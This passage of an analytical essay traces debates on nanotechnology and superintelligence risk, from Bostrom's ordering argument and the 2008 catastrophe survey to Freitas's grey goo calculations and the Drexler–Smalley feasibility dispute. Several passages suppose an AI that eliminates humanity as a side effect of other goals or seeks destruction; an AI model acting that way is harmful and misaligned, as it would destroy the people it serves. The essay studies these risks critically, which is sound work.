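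A little algebra shows what this conclusion depends on. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first. Let a be the chance that superintelligence does so if it comes first, and b the chance that it does so if it comes after nanotechnology. Assume, as the argument needs, that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. The chances of survival are then

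superintelligence first: 1 − a

nanotechnology first: (1 − n) × (1 − b)

Here n is the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity, a is the chance that superintelligence does so if it comes first, and b is the chance that it does so if it comes after nanotechnology. If a and b are equal, superintelligence first is always better. For example, with n at 5 per cent and both a and b at 20 per cent, humanity survives in 80 per cent of cases if superintelligence comes first and 76 per cent if nanotechnology does. But if superintelligence is safer when it comes later, and b falls to 15 per cent, nanotechnology first is slightly better, with humanity surviving in nearly 81 per cent of cases.

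The argument depends on whether superintelligence would be safer or more dangerous in a world that already had nanotechnology. It might be safer because people would have had more years to work out how to give it good goals. Bostrom mentioned in 2002 that nanotechnology would also make it much easier to scan a brain and run a copy of the mind on a computer, which he called uploading. Some people might think this a better route to superintelligence than programming one. He was not sure of this himself, since the same paper lists an uploaded person seizing power among the ways the future could go wrong.

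Bostrom's two conditions are also in tension, because nanotechnology might arrive during any year spent on care. Speed made sense only if assemblers were close. No assembler is in prospect, so n is close to zero for the near future, and Bostrom's 2003 argument gives little reason to hurry AI because of nanotechnology.

### Cheap computing and less controlled AI

The main reason to think b would be larger than a is computing power. In *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology*, Anissimov (2004) put the threshold for surpassing a human brain at 10^17 operations a second, a hundred times the top of Freitas and Merkle's range. He expected even a primitive computer built by nanotechnology to reach this speed on ten watts and fit in a shirt pocket. At the same efficiency, a computer the size of a building could perform 10^27 operations a second on 100 gigawatts, enough to surpass all of humanity.

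Anissimov feared that with so much computing power, programmers who didn't understand intelligence well enough to design a mind could still create one by having a program try enormous numbers of possible designs until one worked. He called this "brute force". Such a search would select for ability, and he thought it would probably produce an AI without the complex goals that make a mind benevolent. The AI might then eliminate humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else.

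Cheap computing could also leave people less time to correct mistakes. Umbrello and Baum explain that an early AI that writes smarter versions of itself may "take off" into superintelligence, and that people can train it to behave well only during the take-off, which faster computers could shorten. They quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a very fast take-off unlikely, but thought it would become more likely as supporting technologies such as nanotechnology advanced. He therefore wanted advanced AI to come as early as possible relative to nanotechnology, the same order Bostrom preferred.

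Part of what Anissimov feared has happened without nanotechnology, as computing power can now partly make up for a lack of understanding. About a hundred of today's AI chips carry out 10^17 operations a second, though they draw tens of kilowatts instead of ten watts. Training is also a search for a system that performs well, and engineers don't write the system's goals line by line. It is more guided than the blind search he described, because each adjustment follows from measured errors and developers then train the system further to behave acceptably.

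### The 2008 survey

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence said that existing computers were already powerful enough for AI, and that researchers just didn't know how to build it. Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected nanofactories within a couple of decades. They warned that the factories could make weapons so powerful that states would have a strong reason to strike first.

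Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the results of an informal survey of the participants, who gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers included these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
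| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes, at 5 per cent each. For nanotechnology weapons, the median was 25 per cent for a million deaths and 10 per cent for a billion. For AI, it was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected few survivors if a superintelligence attacked people at all. The median for extinction from a nanotechnology accident was a tenth of that for nanotechnology weapons, in line with Bostrom's 2002 ranking.

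These figures deserve little weight as forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered, and they advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most experts, and these attendees had the chance to hear advocates for both dangers.

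The survey can't show which technology should come first either. Each figure combines the chance that a technology exists before 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone. For example, someone who answered 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons, and thought they had a 50 per cent chance of existing by then, believed they would have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if they existed. The survey also had no question about whether the danger from AI would change if nanotechnology came first.

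### Umbrello and Baum's assessment

Ten years later, Umbrello and Baum asked whether society should fund research on atomically precise manufacturing, another name for molecular manufacturing. They treated its total value as the sum of its effects on material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, plus a term for anything they had missed. They judged whether each effect was good or bad and roughly how large it might be, but gave no numbers.

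Umbrello and Baum judged the effect of molecular manufacturing on AI to be negative, and potentially large, because faster computers could speed up the take-off. But cheap, tiny sensors might help governments find groups that were developing AI without adequate precautions, though such surveillance would bring its own dangers. The possible benefits outside AI were also large, since cheap solar cells and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. They tentatively concluded that molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm, but said the reverse could be true if the risk from AI or from violent groups turned out to be large.

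One weakness of Umbrello and Baum's equation is that it is a simple sum, which leaves out connections between its terms, as they acknowledge. They note that a single catastrophe could rule out any further space travel. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also end the benefits from wealth and a stable climate, so the harm it does depends on everything else in the sum.

They also objected to the argument for superintelligence first, which Bostrom had repeated in 2014. They argued that it depends on nanotechnology being harmful on balance unless an AI guided it, which nobody had shown. The objection only partly succeeds. Bostrom's argument needs only that nanotechnology carries a chance of extinction that a safe superintelligence would reduce, and this can be true even if nanotechnology is beneficial on balance. But if nanotechnology would also prevent other disasters, delaying it would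 leave people exposed to them for longer, and Bostrom's comparison of two dangers omits this.

More recent writing on AI mostly assumes that superintelligence will come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology alongside bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring.

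## Grey goo calculated and the call to give up the research, 2000 to 2006

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous new technologies. Within weeks, Freitas released a first attempt to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. Joy thought no defence against runaway replicators could be both safe and ready in time, while Freitas thought people would notice them early enough to stop them.

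### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because the products of all three might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages could multiply out of control and, at worst, take down a network. Organisms and machines that multiplied in the same way could do physical damage.

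Joy also expected that far more people would be able to misuse these technologies, because individuals or small groups would need only knowledge to do so. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, so he expected commercial pressure to push the work forward.

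Joy's alarm began with AI in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within decades. In 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 such circuits could make computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for machine intelligence. He thought an intelligent robot could then make improved copies of itself. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. No assembler appeared in that time, and the computing power behind modern AI came from silicon chips.

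Joy rejected Drexler's active shield because a defence that covered the whole biosphere might attack it. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant deciding not to develop technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. American officials had realised that such weapons took great effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Conventions against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993.

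The precedent supports Joy less than he suggested. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued its research in microbiology and on defences. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, and the convention did not provide for inspections that could have looked for it. Joy accepted that checking would be even harder for technologies with so many commercial uses. He thought it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists willing to report their colleagues.

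Joy's view that knowledge alone would be enough to build a replicator also makes relinquishment harder to enforce, because no inspector could find everyone who has that knowledge. Relinquishment therefore has to come earlier, while the research still needs large laboratories. Joy recognised this when he wrote that ideas can't be put back in a box. But at that stage nobody can show that the danger is real, so governments would have to give up a profitable technology based only on an argument.

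### Seventy-six replication times

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) starts with what could supply materials and energy to grey goo, which Freitas renamed global ecophagy. Rock contains plenty of useful elements but almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while proposed nanomachines would need at least 100,000. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy. Freitas estimated that all life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms and is 23 per cent carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon-rich machines.

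His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and weighs 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. If every new part starts work the moment it is finished, the total mass M grows as

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the time elapsed and τ is the replication time. Growing from one replicator to the largest possible mass then takes

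t = τ × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) ≈ 76τ

Freitas thought the practical minimum replication time was about 100 seconds, at which the growth takes 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. With Drexler's 1986 figure of 1,000 seconds, it takes 21 hours. If each copy must be complete before it starts work, the mass only doubles in each period, and the growth takes about 109 periods, or three hours at 100 seconds each. The fastest bacteria divide every fifteen to twenty minutes, but each species can digest only certain foods and needs suitable temperature and acidity.

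The two-hour figure assumes unobstructed growth by a machine that can digest anything alive, never runs short of an element, and always has more living matter nearby.

### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators have to reach their food. If they start from N evenly spaced sites and spread at speed v, covering the Earth takes at least

t = √(4πR²/N) / v

where R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 million metres. Freitas took v to be 10 metres a second, roughly the speed of the wind. From a single site, the replicators need almost four weeks. From 10,000 sites they need about six hours, and from a million about forty minutes. Distance therefore gives real protection against an accident in one laboratory, but very little against an attacker who scatters replicators from aircraft first.

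Scarce elements pose a form of the closure problem that the NASA team had met in its study of a lunar factory. Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for diamondoid parts with the composition of living things and of rock. Sulphur was the scarcest element. It makes up 3.65 to 7.98 per cent of the designs but only about 0.2 per cent of the human body, so a replicator might take up to 41 times as long to collect enough, or three and a half days instead of two hours. But Drexler had designed those parts for a factory with a supply of every element, and someone designing a replicator to work outdoors would avoid sulphur where possible.

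Digesting every kind of living thing would also require very complicated chemistry. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger might come from simpler machines that consumed one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres and the tar in roads. Vehicles would carry them from place to place. He estimated that the world's road asphalt weighs 3 × 10^13 kilograms, less than a hundredth as much as all living matter, so these machines would ruin transport without consuming the biosphere.

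### The heat limit

Waste heat restricts the replicators more than distance or scarce elements do. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. When the temperature is steady, the heat going out equals the heat coming in:

4πR²εσT⁴ = P(sun) + P(machines)

Here T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant equal to 5.67 × 10^-8, and ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas set ε at 0.97, so 4πR²εσ comes to 2.8 × 10^7. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10^17 watts. With no machines, the equation gives 281 kelvins, or 8 °C, which is colder than the real Earth because Freitas left out greenhouse gases. If the machines are to warm the surface by only 4 degrees, to 285 kelvins, they can give off

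P = 2.8 × 10^7 × 285⁴ − 1.75 × 10^17 ≈ 10^16 watts

Freitas took from Drexler an estimate of 100 million joules of waste heat for each kilogram of product, in systems not designed to save energy. Converting 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would then release 5 × 10^23 joules. At 10^16 watts, about a thousand times as much power as humanity used in 2000, this would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

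Growth stops being exponential once the machines reach the heat limit. At 10^16 watts they can build at most 100,000 tons a second, however many there are, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With a limit of 300 kelvins and a replication time of 100 seconds, they reach the limit when they weigh only a hundred-thousandth as much as all living matter, and they must double 17 more times to match it.

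The times below come from Freitas's calculation, converted from seconds.

| Average surface temperature | 100 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 kelvins (12 °C) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 kelvins (27 °C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 320 kelvins (47 °C) | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 373 kelvins (100 °C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

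Freitas labelled these as the times for the last doubling alone, when the machines would convert only half of all living matter. But the values match the energy for converting all of it, so they make sense only as total times. He doubled the four months in the second row to get a total of seven months, which counts the heat twice. He also applied Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine to every kilogram of living matter, even though most of it would end up as sludge. If breaking down the matter that became sludge gave off little heat, all the times would be about a quarter as long.

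Freitas calculated that the oceans and the upper land could absorb the energy from burning the entire biosphere and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the machines would sit on leaves and soil, surrounded by air, which conducts heat poorly, so most of the heat would stay near the surface. This part of his argument is convincing, and it gives the heat limit a firmer basis than the estimates of replication time, because it depends on energy rather than on the design of a machine's arm.

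The figure of 20 months is for machines that hold the warming to about 4 degrees, which Freitas put near the threshold at which climate measurements would immediately reveal them. Machines that did not need to avoid detection could run hotter. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, they could finish in about twelve days before water boiled at the surface. Slower machines would be harder to detect by their heat, but Freitas calculated that they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter each year just to outpace regrowth.

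### Replicators in the air

Freitas concluded that every scenario he had examined appeared to allow early detection and therefore a rapid defence. His case was reasonable for most of them. Replicators on the sea floor that fed on methane and carbon dioxide would noticeably warm the water above them by the time they together weighed 20,000 tons, having used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Solar-powered replicators on bare rock would need at least 2.6 years to match the weight of all living matter.

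Freitas's airborne replicators would leave much less time. They would take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air, run on sunlight and eventually shade the whole Earth. The heat limit offers little protection because most of that sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. He calculated that the smallest version able to survive ultraviolet light would be 275 nanometres in radius, would consist mostly of a graphite shield and would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds.

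Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time to spread, the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Instruments of the time could detect a change in sunlight of about 1 per cent. The dust would take τ × ln(100), or 2,750 × 4.6 = 12,700 seconds, to grow a hundredfold, so defenders would have about 3.5 hours between detecting it and losing all sunlight.

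Freitas proposed to clean the air with robots that do not replicate, carrying a net of carbon fibres fine enough to catch the dust. A load of 88 kilograms from each of a million sites would cover the Earth, but the net would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, and the sky would go dark long before then. He also suggested that dust monitors like those in chip factories might detect the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of their final amount, if someone could make them discriminating enough. Detection at exactly a hundred-millionth would give 14 hours of warning, still less than the time needed for one sweep. A much denser net could filter the air in fifteen minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much mesh, or about 44 million tons.

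The situation is less hopeless than it looks from these figures. From one release site, the wind would take weeks to spread the dust around the world. Once the sky was dark, the machines would shade each other and stop multiplying exponentially, and Freitas estimated that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Most plants could survive a day or two of darkness while the nets removed the dust. But this defense requires a working fleet to be in place at a million sites before the dust is released. Detecting the dust early would be of little use if the nets were still being designed.

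### Finney's objections

The programmer Hal Finney, known for his work on encryption software, replied on a mailing list in May with *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the numbers did not support the reassuring conclusion.

He ridiculed the 20-month scenario because it assumed that replicators could consume the biosphere without anyone noticing. In his parody, people who had just lost New York dismissed the news because the Earth had warmed by no more than four degrees. The parody partly supports Freitas, since people would notice a ruined city even without satellites. But after that, limiting their heat would no longer keep the replicators hidden, so the 20-month estimate would no longer apply.

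Finney also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas's own figure for plants was 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and anyone who wanted a stealthy replicator would try to reduce waste heat. The estimated time depends directly on this number. At 10 megajoules, Freitas's seven months shrink to about three weeks, or twelve days without the double counting. Finney called 10 megajoules modestly better than the biosphere, but it is almost a fourfold improvement on the figure for plants. Digesting every kind of living thing might well be less efficient than photosynthesis, though nobody could rule out a replicator that needed only 10 megajoules.

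Finney added that the best possible machines might finish in as little as 76 seconds, but that estimate is too low. It assumes that the machines replicate in one second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable because arms moving that fast would give off far more heat. Even at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, finishing in less than about a quarter of an hour would produce enough heat to boil water.

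His most damaging objection was that detecting replicators does not stop them. Freitas had argued that defenders could build their machines in advance, that these machines would not have to spend effort copying themselves, and that destroying a machine took fewer resources than building one. He conceded that only the first advantage would fully help once the attackers stopped multiplying and turned to destruction. His plan included 10^21 robots that would enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year to look for intruders. Together they would fit into about 1,000 cubic metres and use only a thousandth of humanity's power, but they would be among the most sophisticated machines anyone had imagined.

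Finney noticed that Freitas had compared these defenders with attackers less efficient than grass. If dangerous replicators are easier to build than the defences, as Drexler thought, they would appear long before the defences were ready. Under the physical limits Freitas calculated, replicators would need weeks or months to destroy the biosphere, but his calculation does not show that anyone would have a defence ready in that time.

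### Would a ban stop the defenders first?

In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage for their own materials, though he wanted computer simulations of them to continue. He also wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface for unexplained heat, and a long-term programme of research on defences. He disagreed with Joy, who wanted to stop the underlying research in molecular manufacturing as well.

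Joy's critics thought giving up the research would be a mistake. In a reply that October, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Freitas and Merkle gave a more specific argument in 2004, and Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, expanded it into a paper. Like Drexler in 1986, they argued that a ban would fail and would hold back responsible groups first. They reasoned that those groups were also the most likely to build defences, so the world would face the first dangerous replicators with nothing to stop them.

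To support this, they quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who said that Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets was why German missiles bombarded London instead of the other way round. The example is weak because nearly seventy years passed between the law and the missiles, and a ban on private experiments left the British government free to develop rockets itself.

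The argument depends on how people would build a replicator. If a small group could do it in secret, a ban would mainly restrain law-abiding people, as Freitas and Merkle feared. But if it took a large, visible programme, a ban might hold for decades, and the time gained could be worth more than any head start. Neither side could settle this in 2000, because nobody knew how to build a replicator. Freitas and Merkle also assumed that research on defences would produce a defence, but much of that research would involve learning to build the replicators it was meant to defend against.

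Joy replied to Freitas later in 2000 that a global shield of nanomachines appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas's own designs illustrate the danger, because whoever controlled robots that entered every cell on Earth could kill any living thing, and the robots, like Drexler's shield, might mistake something harmless for an intruder. Even his net for airborne dust would have to distinguish replicators from spores and soot, and he noted that people would have to inspect birds and insects before letting them through.

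In 2003 Joy told *Wired* that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should do what they could to give the good guys a head start. Freitas presented this as an admission that Joy had been wrong. The remark suggests that Joy had become less confident in a complete halt, but restrictions that slow everyone else down could also give the good guys a head start.

Freitas proposed regulating molecular manufacturing as governments already regulate drugs and explosives. Anyone can buy a highway flare, for example, but only a few states may own a nuclear bomb. He would ban foraging replicators but allow ordinary factories. He compared future emergency services for accidents with firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft. In 2004 he and Merkle had written that such measures would be as effective against replicators as against fire, but in the 2006 version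 Freitas wrote only that they might be. He also added that invasive species can do severe damage before the biosphere adapts to them. Invasive species seem a better comparison than fire, because fire cannot cross an ocean or adapt to whatever people use against it.

### What the Foresight Guidelines ask of developers

The Foresight Guidelines of June 2000 describe how such regulation might begin. Freitas and Merkle compare them with the rules that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, before governments had written any laws for it. Besides encrypting a replicator's plans, developers are supposed to:

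- make it depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin", or on broadcast instructions
- program a date on which it stops working
- route its control signals through the whole device, so that no part can work alone
- keep records that allow others to trace what it has copied
- study its effects on the environment, and protect the designs from theft

Under the guidelines, anyone could have nanotechnology products that didn't threaten global security, but only people who had agreed to the guidelines would get the equipment to develop new ones. Companies that complied might pay less for insurance, and companies or governments that refused would have less access to patents, technology and markets.

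These rules are sensible protection against accidents, because a replicator that followed all of them could escape only if several independent safeguards failed. The penalties would influence a company that wanted customers but would do little to deter a secret weapons programme. The rules are also unevenly worded, banning copying in the natural environment outright but only discouraging mutation outside a sealed laboratory.

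Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Freitas and Merkle, was the first company to support the guidelines, and its chief executive wanted funding agencies to require applicants to follow them. In 2003 members of the Foresight Institute helped amend a nanotechnology bill in the United States House of Representatives. The House version called for a safety study covering self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices.

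### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler came to think the debate had focused on the wrong machine. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". In the passages that Freitas quotes, they argue that factories could quickly multiply their own productive capacity without containing any machine that moves about, lives off natural resources or gradually mutates. The Foresight Institute explained that Drexler's early interest in self-replication came from the biological model in his 1981 paper, and that the logic of the technology had since led to a non-biological approach.

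Phoenix's organisation had explained why a factory accident would not produce grey goo. A runaway replicator needs five abilities in one tiny machine. It has to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry and interpret its own plans, turn whatever it finds into usable molecules, and build with them. The machines in a nanofactory can only build, and they stop working if removed or unplugged. Making grey goo would therefore require developing the other four abilities and fitting all five together, which nobody could do by mistake. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of creating grey goo by accident.

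That is true of people who build only factories, but someone might deliberately build a free-living replicator for a harmless purpose, such as cleaning up an oil spill, and then lose control of it. Phoenix and Drexler thought people would have little incentive to build one because factories would be simpler and more efficient. They also wanted the law to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, a position that agreed with Freitas's and was close to Joy's.

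Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, described how the grey goo image had affected his field. In 1986 he had worried that people would be so attracted by cures for cancer and cheap energy that they would ignore the risks, so he sketched a worst case. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology. The word "nanotechnology" had also spread to many almost unrelated kinds of research. He thought scientists in those fields wanted to distance themselves from grey goo, and so falsely claimed that his original ideas were impossible. In his view, the denials and the polarisation that followed had held back both research and discussion.

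Drexler still believed it would have been irresponsible to leave out the risks. He would have chosen a less catchy name than grey goo, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have introduced the desktop factory sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. This account is plausible, but it gives his critics' motives more weight than their reasons, and some chemists had objections that did not depend on whether the machines could escape. Much of the confusion began with his own book, which had relied on free-moving assemblers.

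Replacing replicators with factories does not remove the danger of deliberate misuse, which Drexler had come to regard as the main one. A nanofactory that copied itself every hour could become nearly 17 million factories in a day if someone supplied the molecules and power, and all of them could make weapons. Phoenix and Drexler expected weapons that do not replicate to be easier to build than grey goo and more attractive to governments, so they wanted discussion to focus on military competition and arms control. Their reassurance about grey goo depends on what people who want useful products would choose to build. It applies much less to a government, small group or AI that wanted destruction and had the skill to add the missing abilities.

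## The dispute over feasibility and the laboratory record, 2001 to 2026

Drexler suspected that scientists called his ideas impossible to escape the image of grey goo. Some probably did, but his critics also had technical objections. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn Smalley into nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of a national research programme in the United States.

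### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. Its subtitle gives "never" as the date when Drexler's robots will arrive. When two molecules react, perhaps a dozen atoms around the new bond also shift. Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to all fit around the reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers".

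Drexler answered Richard Smalley with an open letter in 2003. That December, the journalist Rudy Baum introduced it and three further letters to readers of Chemical & Engineering News in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). Drexler called the "fingers" in Smalley's objection a straw man. He argued that his machines would hold reactive molecules, not separate atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers.

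Smalley and Drexler disagreed about what would control the atoms when an arm holds one molecule against another. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, six of which describe only the position and orientation of the whole group. The arm sets at most six of the remaining 24, three distances and three angles. Smalley argued that something had to control the other 18. Drexler replied that chemical bonds already do this, because atoms stay attached to their neighbours while the two molecules come together. Drexler was right that the reaction doesn't need Smalley's extra "fingers" to hold the atoms, since every reaction in a flask happens without them.

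Smalley's last letter contains a better objection. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. The 18 free coordinates settle by themselves, and they may settle into the wrong product. If two reactions compete, the ratio of wrong outcomes to right ones is roughly

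e^(−ΔE/kT)

where ΔE is the extra energy needed to start the wrong reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, kT is 0.026 electronvolts. To reach one error in 10^15, the rate that Drexler had calculated for mature arms, ΔE has to be about 0.9 electronvolts, or a quarter of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. Some reactions would meet this requirement and others wouldn't, so chemists have to examine them one by one.

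Neither man did this in the letters. Smalley thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, but he gave no calculation. Drexler described one reaction as an illustration. A tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and inserts it into a strained bond on the workpiece. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon behind.

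They also argued about water. Smalley took Drexler's mention of enzymes to mean that assemblers would contain them. He asked where the enzymes would come from, how the machine would replace damaged ones, and how it could make anything that is unstable in water. He pointed out that living things can't make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Smalley overstated the role of water. Chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes keep working in organic solvents with only a trace of it. But his request that Drexler describe the new chemistry was reasonable. Drexler mostly described engineering, such as conveyors, computers and spare parts. He added that controlling position prevents most side reactions by keeping apart molecules that shouldn't react. That is an advantage over mixing chemicals in a flask, but molecules that do meet can still react in the wrong way.

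Smalley never engaged with the calculations in *Nanosystems*. They had received little scientific scrutiny, although Drexler wrote that they had withstood a decade of it. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probes, said that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and that nobody had formally published a very comprehensive summary of the criticism.

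### Working against the grain

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, wrote in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) that he did not think stiff nanomachines fundamentally contradicted any physical law, but that this approach was "the least likely to deliver results". Conventional engineering works badly at small sizes in water, because the liquid acts like thick syrup, heat shakes every part, and surfaces stick together. Jones advised engineers to copy cells, which use the shaking and stickiness to fold their proteins and assemble their machines. He also thought people had little reason to fear grey goo, because evolution had already optimised life for these conditions over billions of years.

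The success of cells is good evidence that soft machines suit water, but weaker evidence about a dry factory in a sealed vacuum, where evolution has never operated. A vacuum removes the viscous drag of water, but heat and sticky surfaces remain. Jones discussed these in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) responded to a later article by Jones, calling his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers".

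Jones's first concern was that the parts might not keep their shape. Atoms at a bare surface lack neighbours on one side, so they often rearrange, and some small diamond clusters develop a graphite-like coating. Freitas and Merkle answered that most diamond particles of this size stay diamond if other atoms, usually hydrogen, cap their surfaces. This is a good answer for finished parts, but during construction the tools have to remove the caps where they are about to build.

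Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating how far heat moves the tip of an arm. But Drexler had applied it to only one design, and the mountings of a real machine would wobble too. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that scanning probe microscopes have held their tips in place with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. But the frame of such a microscope is large and heavy, while the supports in a nanofactory would be nearly as small as the arms.

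Jones compared the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with computer simulations of sliding diamond surfaces and found Drexler's figures much too low. Freitas and Merkle cited experiments in which mismatched surfaces slid with almost no friction. Those experiments show that very low friction is possible, but they don't give the total friction in a machine packed with moving surfaces. Drexler's electric motor raised a different problem because it needs electrons to jump across tiny gaps between parts that don't touch. The current changes about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre change in the gap, so a wobble of 0.02 nanometres, typical for a stiff arm, would change the current by more than half.

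Jones also asked how a factory could take in raw materials while keeping out water and oxygen, which would damage its tools. A factory that makes a kilogram of diamond an hour takes in about 5 × 10^25 carbon atoms in that time. If its filter admits one foreign molecule for every million carbon atoms, 5 × 10^19 get in every hour, thousands for each of its 14 quadrillion arms. A second filter as good as the first would reduce this to one for every 280 arms, and a third to one for every 280 million. So the filters would not have to be perfect, as long as they failed independently. But nobody had designed such a filter in atomic detail out of rigid materials, and the pumps in cell membranes, which Drexler's supporters cited as a precedent, are flexible.

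The two sides also explained the lack of results differently. Freitas and Merkle wrote that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of intense research because nobody had paid for it. Jones thought few scientists applied for money because few believed the machinery would work. In the comments under his post, he said he would reject a $50 million development proposal but give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies.

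The magazine IEEE Spectrum ran Jones's later article in 2008, with a contents page stating that medical nanorobots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* notes that the article's subtitle did not make that claim.

### What the 2006 review could and couldn't calculate

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both his letters. Congress had ordered only a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without outside control, but the National Research Council's committee chose to also consider molecular manufacturing. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reports the committee's conclusions.

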